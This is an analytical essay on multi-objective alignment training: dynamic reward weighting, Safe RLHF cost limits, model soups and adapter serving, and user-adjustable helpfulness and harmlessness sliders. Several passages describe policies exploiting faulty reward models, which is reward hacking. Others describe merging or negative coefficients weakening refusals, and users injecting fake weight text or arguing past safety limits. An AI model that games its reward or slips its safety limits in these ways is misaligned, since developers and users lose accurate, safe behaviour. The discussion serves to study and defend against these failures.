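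These experiments also reveal little about the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. On the one safety dataset, the reward for helpfulness was a word count, and the starting model already scored 0.999 on harmlessness because the classifier measured toxic language rather than dangerous advice.

### Changing the weights during training

Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, keeps a running average of each reward's covariance with the policy update. When that average is below a target, COVER raises the reward's weight:

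log w_m ← log w_m + rate · max(0, target − average covariance)

With the highest target Lu and Jiang tried, the small Qwen2.5 model's final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%. By then, accuracy had 74% of the total weight instead of a third, and the brevity score had fallen from 0.96 to 0.86. A developer who wanted equal weights would not get them from COVER. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that it protects one reward at the expense of another. It also reacts too slowly to a sudden collapse. The summaries lost nearly half their coverage in the first ten steps, before the weight on coverage had moved much.

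Two earlier methods come from *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). One keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest policy extends the Pareto front. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would cancel any factor the whole group shares, so the gains reported for this method with GRPO may be due to chance.

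The other method works without preference weights from a user. It starts with equal weights and calculates the gradient g_i of each reward, the direction in which the parameters should move to raise it. Then it updates the weights:

w_i ← w_i · exp(rate · g_i·(g_1 + … + g_K)), rescaled to add up to one

A reward gains weight if its gradient is large or points the same way as the others. On mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B and GRPO, this weighting reduced answer length to 650 tokens, compared with 861 under fixed equal weights, with slightly higher accuracy at 83.6%. The model learned brevity quickly, so the weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the freed weight went to accuracy.

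This rule could be dangerous when a safety reward is in the minority. If helpfulness and politeness both have the gradient (1, 0) and harmlessness has (−1, 0.5), the three gradients sum to (1, 0.5). The exponent is then positive for the first two rewards and negative for harmlessness, so the rule reduces the weight on harmlessness because it conflicts with the others.

Lu and colleagues report limited gains on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter answers came with lower accuracy. In Lu and Jiang's later tests on the small Qwen2.5 model, the gradient method ended at 36.1% accuracy and fixed weights at 35.9%. Qwen3-8B gave the best results in 2025 and was also the larger model that improved on all three rewards in 2026. Adjusting weights may therefore work mainly where the criteria can already improve together.

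### A limit instead of a weight

Some developers want the most helpful policy that keeps harm below a limit, rather than one that trades harmlessness for helpfulness at a fixed rate. *Safe RLHF* (2023) set up training this way, with a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harmfulness. Annotators compared answers on each criterion separately.

A cost limit needs a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack, so the cost model also learns from labels that mark individual answers as safe or unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that each label works like a comparison with a reference answer, and that an answer counts as safe if its cost is zero or less.

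Training then maximises the average of R minus the KL penalty while keeping the average of C at or below d. To enforce this limit, the method trains the policy on R − μ·(C − d), where μ is a multiplier that changes during training. μ rises when the average of C exceeds d, so that harm counts for more, and falls when the average is below d.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies a similar procedure to models that also read images. It estimates separate advantages for reward and cost, which PPO can combine as

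A = (A_reward − μ·A_cost) / (1 + μ)

At μ = 3, for example, the cost has three quarters of the weight. So this is scalarised training in which the limit determines the weights. Separate critics are useful because those weights keep changing.

In the tablet example, if the cost is 5 minus the harmlessness score, the full answer has a cost of 4, the refusal −4 and the careful answer −2. With β = 2 and a starting model that gives each answer a third of the time, the best policy without a cost limit has an average cost of 2.3. Limiting the average cost to zero raises μ to about 0.51, and the policy then gives the careful answer 60% of the time, the full answer 35% and the refusal 5%. More than a third of its answers are still dangerous, because the safe answers offset them in the average.

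The full distribution of costs is more informative than the average. *BeaverTails* (2023) shows the whole distribution for prompts meant to provoke harmful answers shifting towards lower costs after Alpaca-7B is trained with Safe RLHF. These costs are estimated by a cost model, so they don't reflect harms the model fails to detect.

A finished policy may not even satisfy the average limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the limit is met. In one of Lu and Jiang's tests, a policy trained with a multiplier method scored 0.58 on brevity, below the required minimum of 0.85.

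The 2025 method, HC-RLHF, requires the cost limit to hold with high confidence, using a check similar to an ordinary statistical test. Suppose 100 new answers have an average cost of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 2. The upper 95% confidence bound on the true average is +0.23, so the policy fails a limit of zero. With 2,000 answers and the same average and standard deviation, the bound is −0.03 and the policy passes. The test guards against sampling error but not against errors in the cost model.

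*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method called RAD, which addresses the offsetting problem more directly by constraining the distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and makes the trade-off during text generation. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) considers one main objective with a minimum score for each of the others.

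Nothing in a soup with fixed coefficients enforces a cost limit. If linear mode connectivity holds, the soup's average cost is at most the λ-weighted average of the copies' costs. In the tablet example, the helpful and harmless copies have average costs of 2.3 and −3.4, so giving the harmless copy a λ of at least 0.41 would then keep the soup's average cost within the limit. But linear mode connectivity is a hypothesis, and the soup in Tan and colleagues' experiment violated it. Developers therefore have to measure the soup's cost, and do so again whenever they replace a copy.

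Even then, a single λ applies to every prompt. Raising it to make medical answers safer may also make the model more hesitant about recipes. Constrained training can teach the model caution about medicines without changing how it answers questions about recipes. If no λ gives answers that are both safe enough and useful, the developer needs more training or a different way of merging.

### When a reward model is wrong

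A limit or a weight only helps if the scores measure what developers think they measure. The standard way to study faulty reward models is to use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) credits this method to Gao and colleagues. Researchers train a smaller reward model on data labelled by the gold model, then use the smaller model to train a policy. The policy's gold score rises at first but often falls later, while its score from the smaller model keeps rising. Larger reward models and more training data reduce this over-optimisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends checking the finished policy with new human judgments and adversarial prompts.

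The formula for the best policy under several rewards can also show how an error in one reward model affects the trained model. Suppose the helpfulness model wrongly adds 8 points to any answer with an invented citation. The starting model invents one in 1% of its answers, β is 1, and nothing else affects the scores. Training on helpfulness alone multiplies the odds of an invented citation by e⁸, so the trained copy invents one in 97% of its answers. Training on the equally weighted sum of two rewards, with a weight of one half each, multiplies the odds by e⁴, which raises the rate to 36%.

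An ideal mixture of the helpful and harmless copies also gives 36%, because the geometric mean halves the change in log-odds. If the harmlessness model deducts 4 points for invented citations, the figure drops to 7% for both methods. So averaging doesn't by itself protect against a faulty reward. Any difference between the methods must come from imperfect training or from merging parameters instead of probabilities.

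Joint training has an advantage here because both reward models score every answer, so the harmlessness model can counteract the error while invented citations are still rare. The helpful copy trains without that check and may start producing text unlike the harmlessness model's training data. The harmlessness model's scores for the averaged model's answers could then be unreliable too.

A model soup is easier to repair than a single policy trained on a weighted sum of the rewards. If developers discover after training that the helpfulness reward was faulty, they can lower the weight (λ) of the copy trained on it, or retrain that copy and keep the others. The single policy needs a new training run on the corrected sum. Averaging can also dilute changes that only one copy has learned, including those that exploit a faulty reward, but it dilutes useful skills in the same way.

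Rame and colleagues argue that averaging the weights of models trained on different rewards reduces the harm from badly designed rewards. In captioning tests, they evaluated weight averages of two models on measures that neither model had trained on. Intermediate averages scored higher than an interpolation between the two models' scores would predict. This supports using several imperfect rewards when the true reward lies between them. The tests didn't cover reward models that a policy had learned to exploit.

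More reward models also give a policy more errors to exploit. In a weighted sum, one large error can outweigh several accurate scores. Separate critic heads don't correct these errors, because each head learns to predict the scores its reward model will give, including scores that are too high. They do make it easier to notice one reward rising while the others fall.

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed that training stop pursuing a reward once it no longer tracks quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. Developers first train policies without a KL penalty and compare the reward model's scores with the gold scores to find where quality peaks. They then train a policy to reach the reward score at that peak while staying as close as possible to the starting model, using a Lagrange multiplier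 as in Safe RLHF. The original work used several rewards. When rewards rise together, developers can't safely choose each target separately, because reaching one may push another past its peak. The method also needs a trustworthy measure of quality to find the peaks.

Averaging can help a policy gain reward without moving as far from its starting model. Near the start, the reward grows roughly in proportion to the distance moved, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that distance. Averaging a trained model's weights equally with those of its starting model therefore keeps about half the gain at a quarter of the divergence. *WARP*, published in 2024 by a Google DeepMind team that included Rame, uses this effect. The team trained several copies on the same reward, merged them, and moved the result partway back towards the starting model. They reported a better trade-off between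 reward and KL divergence for Google's Gemma models.

WARP trains its copies on the same reward model, so they can all learn the same exploit, and averaging them would preserve it. Staying closer to the starting model limits the damage, but a KL penalty already partly does this. Averaging copies trained on different rewards is more likely to weaken an error that only one reward model makes.

### Losing safety training in a merge

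Merging can undo safety training even if every reward model is accurate. If only the copy trained for harmlessness has learned to refuse a certain kind of request, averaging its weights equally with another copy's halves the parameter changes behind that refusal. Refusing is often an all-or-nothing choice, so a weaker tendency to refuse may lead the model to answer. The merged model can therefore keep most of that copy's average harmlessness score and still answer a few dangerous prompts.

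In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that common merging methods can pass on a model's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise. They propose adding safety examples to the data used to choose the merging coefficients. For a rewarded soup, this would mean testing each candidate λ on dangerous requests as well as ordinary ones. Developers can also train the model again after merging, as Cohere did with Command A.

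Coefficients outside the range from 0 to 1 need care. Rame and colleagues found that developers can deliberately reduce a reward by using a negative coefficient. If a developer extended an ordinary soup as Bone Soups does and gave the harmless copy a negative λ, the result could be less safe than a model with no harmlessness training.

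## What users and operators can adjust

Researchers chose the weights and coefficients in these experiments. In a product, the model's developer, an operator (a company that builds a service on the model) or the user could choose them.

A multi-head critic by itself gives users nothing to adjust. Developers can change the reward weights w during training, but they normally discard the critic afterwards, and the finished policy has one fixed trade-off between the rewards. Users can adjust that trade-off only if the policy takes w as an input, if value models guide generation, or if a service can still mix several trained copies.

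### Who can change the trade-off, and when

The table compares the methods for N rewards and M trade-offs. In it, k is the number of candidate tokens the value models score at each step.

| Method | When the trade-off can change | Training runs | Models stored | Extra cost per request | Adding a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalarised training, with one or several value heads | Before training | M | M | None | M new runs |
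| Soup merged in advance | Per deployment | N | N copies and up to M merged models | None | One new run and a new search for λ |
| Soup mixed on demand | Per request | N | One base model and N adapters | N small corrections in each adapted layer | One new run and a new search for λ |
| Conditioned policy | Per request | 1 | 1 | A few extra tokens in the prompt | One new run with the longer list of rewards |
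| Value-guided decoding | Within a response | N value models, none for the policy | The starting model and N value models | Up to k·N value-model passes per token | One new value model |

An operator with M scalarised models can let users choose among them, but a setting in between requires another training run. Soups and value-guided decoding make it easiest to add a criterion, though going from four rewards to five increases the number of possible λ settings from 286 to 1,001 on a grid with steps of 0.1. Someone has to test these settings or rely on a shortcut such as λ = w.

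To remove a criterion from a soup, the operator sets its λ to zero and rescales the others. With guided decoding, the operator stops running that criterion's value model. Scalarised policies need retraining. A conditioned policy accepts a weight of zero but may not ignore the criterion as a result. In the MOC method of He and colleagues, the penalty turns a weight of zero into a target two standard deviations below the average reward, so a user who sets harmlessness to zero because it seems irrelevant to a recipe is asking for an unusually low harmlessness score.

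Gupta and colleagues note that averaging models' weights requires the models to have the same architecture, while mixing their output probabilities requires only the same tokenizer, the rule that splits text into tokens. An operator could therefore mix the outputs of a large model and a small one from the same family, but could not average their weights.

Only guided decoding makes it simple to change w halfway through an answer, for example when a conversation about cooking turns to medicines. A service could also switch adapters midway, but the new policy would have to continue the old one's opening. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related change, switching adapters off partway through answers to save time. On medical questions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost only 0.63 percentage points of accuracy when it used the adapter just to read the prompt and for one step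 of generation. On database queries, a Mistral model did worse when it dropped the adapter after two steps than straight after reading the prompt. The adapter had begun queries that the base model struggled to finish, much as the two copies in the earlier two-token example favoured an opening that they would continue differently.

### Mixing adapters for each request

A soup merged once for all users adds no delay, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes for any single LoRA adapter, but soups need extra computation when each request has its own λ. This difference can reconcile Rame and colleagues' claim that soups add no computational overhead with Gupta and colleagues' decision to list them among the methods that need more computation to run.

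Without adapters, using a different λ for each request would be impractical. Services process many requests together so that they can read the model's parameters from memory once for the whole batch. A batch of 256 requests, each with a different λ, would need 256 merged models, which would take up about 3.6 terabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model stored in 16-bit numbers.

With LoRA, all the copies share the same original weights W and differ only in their corrections B_k·A_k. For request i with input x_i, a layer can calculate

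W·x_i + Σ_k λ_(i,k) · B_k·(A_k·x_i)

The result is the same as merging the weights first, because the coefficients sum to one and matrix multiplication is linear. The service multiplies all the inputs by W in one batch, as *EdgeLoRA* (2025) describes for requests with unrelated adapters, and then adds the corrections. Each user's trade-off takes only N numbers to store.

This also saves storage. In *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) put a typical adapter at about 1% of the model's size. A 200-billion-parameter model stored in 8-bit numbers takes 200 gigabytes, so each adapter would take about 2 gigabytes. With one adapter per criterion, four criteria would need about 8 gigabytes, however many trade-offs users choose. Saving a separate adapter for each of 500 users would take about a terabyte.

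Saving an adapter per user would also slow the service down. When Li and colleagues increased the number of different adapters in a batch of 256 requests from 8 to 128, the time for each generation step rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds with the Llama model and from 35.7 to 80.0 with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Part of the delay was avoidable, because the standard software gave every adapter enough blocks of work for the whole batch. An adapter serving ten requests got sixteen blocks when it needed one. Fitting the blocks to the requests cut the time spent on adapters by about 28%.

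A soup with N shared adapters should avoid most of this slowdown. Every request uses the same adapters, so together they behave like one adapter of N times the rank (the small inner dimension of A and B), with λ scaling its parts differently for each request. Four rank-32 adapters, for example, would have a combined rank of 128. However, a larger rank can delay the start of an answer. In tests by Jaiswal and colleagues, Llama 7B took 2.7 times as long to start answering a 2,000-token prompt with a rank-128 adapter as with a rank-8 one, though the difference was small during the rest of the answer.

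Gupta and colleagues object that mixing for each query takes more computation as the number of objectives grows and the weights become finer. This calculation also takes more computation with more objectives, but not with finer weights, since λ = 0.37 takes no more arithmetic than λ = 0.5.

Operators could also merge the weights for the most popular settings in advance. Jaiswal and colleagues studied a week of traffic at an unnamed company, where five adapters for one model received more than 70% of its requests. Users might likewise concentrate on a few trade-offs, and many may never want a mixture. At the image-generation service studied in *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026), only 1.6% of requests used more than one adapter. The extra time for those requests came mainly from merging weights and running the adapters concurrently,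 and less from loading them.

Conditioned policies avoid this problem because every request uses the same parameters, but they can still lose some efficiency. A service often saves its calculations for a long set of instructions that every conversation shares. If w comes before those instructions, the calculations depend on w, so requests with different values of w can't share them. A service that allows 11 values could save 11 versions.

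### A slider position is not a preference

Suppose an operator gives users a slider between "helpful" and "harmless" and connects it directly to λ. In the quadratic model, the best λ_k is proportional to the preference weight w_k times the reward's curvature. With a curvature of 1 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, someone who cares equally about both needs λ = (0.2, 0.8). The middle of the slider gives λ = (0.5, 0.5), which is best for someone who puts 80% of their preference weight on helpfulness.

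If the copies are one unit apart, the even mix loses 0.25 points of helpfulness and 1 point of harmlessness compared with the copy that scores best on each. At λ = (0.2, 0.8), the losses are 0.64 and 0.16. The average loss falls from 0.625 to 0.40, so a user who chose the even mix because of its label would get a noticeably worse model.

Developers can correct this without knowing the curvatures. They can score the soup at several values of λ and label the slider with the results, or convert each w into the λ that gives the highest weighted score on test prompts. They would have to repeat the measurements after retraining a copy.

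A conditioned policy takes w directly, so this conversion disappears, but the policy may still respond unevenly. He and colleagues tested whether each method's rewards followed the order of the weights. They drew each setting's two average rewards as a point on a graph, ranked the points by their angle from the reference point (−2, −2), and compared that ranking with the order of the weights using Kendall's τ:

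τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

| Method | Settings of w | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scalarised training | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded soups | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 11 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The paper says that MOC "significantly outperforms all the baselines" on this test, but scalarised training has the same scores, and the soups score almost as high. Eleven settings form 55 pairs, so a single pair in the wrong order lowers the score to 53/55, or 0.96. Only Rewards-in-Context is clearly behind, at 0.78, which corresponds to six wrong pairs.

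Scalarised training and MOC both got every pair right, but scalarised training had an easier test because its five settings form only ten pairs. A perfect order is much less likely to arise by chance with MOC's 11 settings, so MOC's p-value is 0.00000005, compared with 0.017 for scalarised training.

A slider can put scores in the right order and still be poorly calibrated. If the first nine steps of a harmlessness slider raised the score from 5.0 to 5.1 and the tenth raised it to 9.0, τ would still be 1. The angle also doesn't measure quality, because a policy can have the same angle as one that scores higher on both rewards. For MOC, the gap between each reward and its target would measure calibration more directly, and MOC's penalty already uses that gap in training.

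MOC's correlation was weaker with three rewards, and it also varied among them. It was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness. A person with three sliders could raise the one for helpfulness and get a less helpful answer.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

Some preferences can't be expressed by any setting of a linear slider. Suppose a user wants the most helpful answer with a harmlessness score of at least 7. The system has two questions to answer and chooses between two candidate answers for each.

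| Question | First answer (helpful, harmless) | Second answer (helpful, harmless) | The user wants | Weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 6) | (6, 8) | Second | w_help below 0.4 |
| B | (8, 7) | (6, 10) | First | w_help above 0.6 |

No single w gives the right result for both questions. A weighted sum trades harmlessness for helpfulness at the same rate at every score, but for this user no amount of helpfulness makes up for a harmlessness score below 7, and extra harmlessness above 7 has no value. A system that generates several answers can apply this rule directly by rejecting those below 7 and keeping the most helpful of the rest. Constrained training can build in a limit, but usually only on the average across answers. Rewards-in-Context puts the desired scores in the prompt, which comes closer to what this user wants, though the policy's answers may miss those scores.

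A user may also want different behaviour for different topics, such as blunt comments on an essay but careful advice about medicines. The operator then needs a classifier to recognise the topic and pick a w or λ for each request. Conditioned policies and soups mixed on demand can both use its output. A conversation that covers two topics is harder to handle, and a misclassified question gets the wrong weights.

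A slider also changes how the policy writes the whole answer, so users can't use it to correct just one false sentence. Raising the accuracy weight may change the answer's length too, since Wu and colleagues' most accurate setting produced the longest answers. Their reward models score each sentence, so a service could instead use them to find the error and have the policy rewrite only that part.

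### How people use sliders

Two recent user studies tested sliders for language models. Both used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activations as it generates text, so their results apply to sliders as a control but not to mixing rewards.

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) asked 14 people to plan gifts, trips and meals with four versions of a chatbot. Participants first rated their preferences, for example between budget and luxury. The correlation between these ratings and the chatbot's suggestions was 0.46 when people used a slider and 0.11 when they could only type.

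A third version showed people pairs of answers and adjusted the setting towards the ones they preferred. It had the highest correlation, at 0.59. Operators could easily copy this procedure with soups, because two values of λ give two answers without any training. But the settings it produced were almost unrelated to what the chatbot then suggested (a correlation of 0.04), so much of the match may have come from what people typed. One participant ended up with a strong budget setting and had to keep asking for more luxurious gifts.

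Despite the better match, ratings of satisfaction, control and willingness to use the chatbot again showed no significant difference between any of the steered versions and typing alone. Six people were most willing to reuse the slider, five preferred a version that learned from their messages, and three preferred the paired answers. With 14 participants, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

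In *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), 16 people revised short texts with sliders such as "formality" and "urgency", and by typing instructions. On a seven-point scale, the median effort rating was 2 with sliders and 6 with typing. Tasks took an average of 3.2 minutes with sliders and 5.7 with typing, and people felt equally successful with both. Fifteen of the 16 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in writing, which suggests that sliders can help people notice what they want.

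Participants were less sure that each slider changed only what its label described. Their median rating of 4.5 was not reliably above neutral. Sliders for rewards could have the same problem, since a reward model for helpfulness may also score longer answers higher. Most participants tracked such side effects by comparing the new text with the old, and an interface could offer that comparison with any of the methods here.

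These studies involved low-risk tasks, and the people moving the sliders were mostly choosing for themselves. According to *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), there is little research on how users can help align a model's values while they use it.

### Letting users lower harmlessness

Rame and colleagues argue that one model cannot suit everyone, and that training towards a consensus can represent marginalised groups unfairly. This argument is somewhat persuasive for harmlessness. A pharmacist asking about the neighbour's tablets may need the dose comparison that a cautious model withholds, and a novelist may need help writing a convincing poisoner. The crowdworkers who rated the training answers didn't know who would be asking. He and colleagues treat any non-negative weights w that sum to one as a valid preference, so a user could give harmlessness zero weight.

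The main argument for limits is that moving the slider may hurt someone other than the user. Someone who takes the wrong tablets mostly risks their own health, but someone who uses a false identity to work at a bank puts its customers at risk. A service usually can't check whether a user who claims to be a pharmacist is one. Limits also protect people who move a slider without understanding what it does.

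Much of the disagreement comes from using one harmlessness score for very different things, such as swearing, excessive warnings and instructions for poisoning someone. With separate reward models for tone and for dangerous help, an operator could let users adjust the first and keep the second fixed. This requires one more reward model, and people would still disagree about some cases, such as the pharmacist's question.

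An operator could set a minimum harmlessness weight, but the right minimum depends on what the policy can do. In the tablet example, a minimum just over 25% rules out the full answer if the policy can write the careful answer well, but the minimum has to be just over 50% if the policy can only write the clumsy version.

The effect of a given weight also depends on the training method. On the fake-identity question from Gupta and colleagues, the policies trained with online DPO and with reinforcement learning gave opposite advice at the same harmlessness weight of 0.2. The Rewards-in-Context answer included a proposal for a résumé with a false name and address, and a warning about getting caught. An operator therefore has to test the answers at the minimum weight instead of relying on the number alone.

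A limit is easiest to enforce with scalarised training, because the developer can choose not to train any policy below the minimum. With soups, the operator can reject any λ that gives the harmless copy too little weight, but must choose the minimum λ based on the preference weight it produces. With curvatures of 1 and 4, a minimum λ of 0.4 for the harmless copy guarantees harmlessness only 14% of the preference weight. Guaranteeing 40% requires a minimum λ of 0.73.

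Developers can also build the limit into the copies. If they train the "helpful" copy on 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, and the "harmless" copy on a larger share of harmlessness, every model in an ordinary average has been trained with at least 30% harmlessness. The merged model still needs testing, because merging can weaken refusals. The limit also holds only while the operator controls the coefficients, since someone who has downloaded the copies can give the "harmless" one a negative λ.

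For a conditioned policy, the service can correct the user's weights before writing them into the prompt. If a user asks for 0.9 helpfulness and 0.1 harmlessness and the minimum for harmlessness is 0.4, the policy receives 0.6 and 0.4. The service also has to remove any text in the user's message that imitates these weights, because the policy reads the real weights and the message alike as text. The user can still argue against the setting in ordinary words. Participants in Bo and colleagues' study successfully asked for suggestions that went against the steering. This was useful when the setting was wrong, but it would be a weakness in a safety limit.

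Guided decoding allows a stricter rule, in which the operator fixes the weight on the harmlessness forecast and also rejects any continuation whose forecast falls below a threshold, whatever the user's settings. The rule depends on accurate forecasts, and it applies only when the guide is running. If the starting model has had no safety training, anyone who can run it without the guide can avoid the limit completely.
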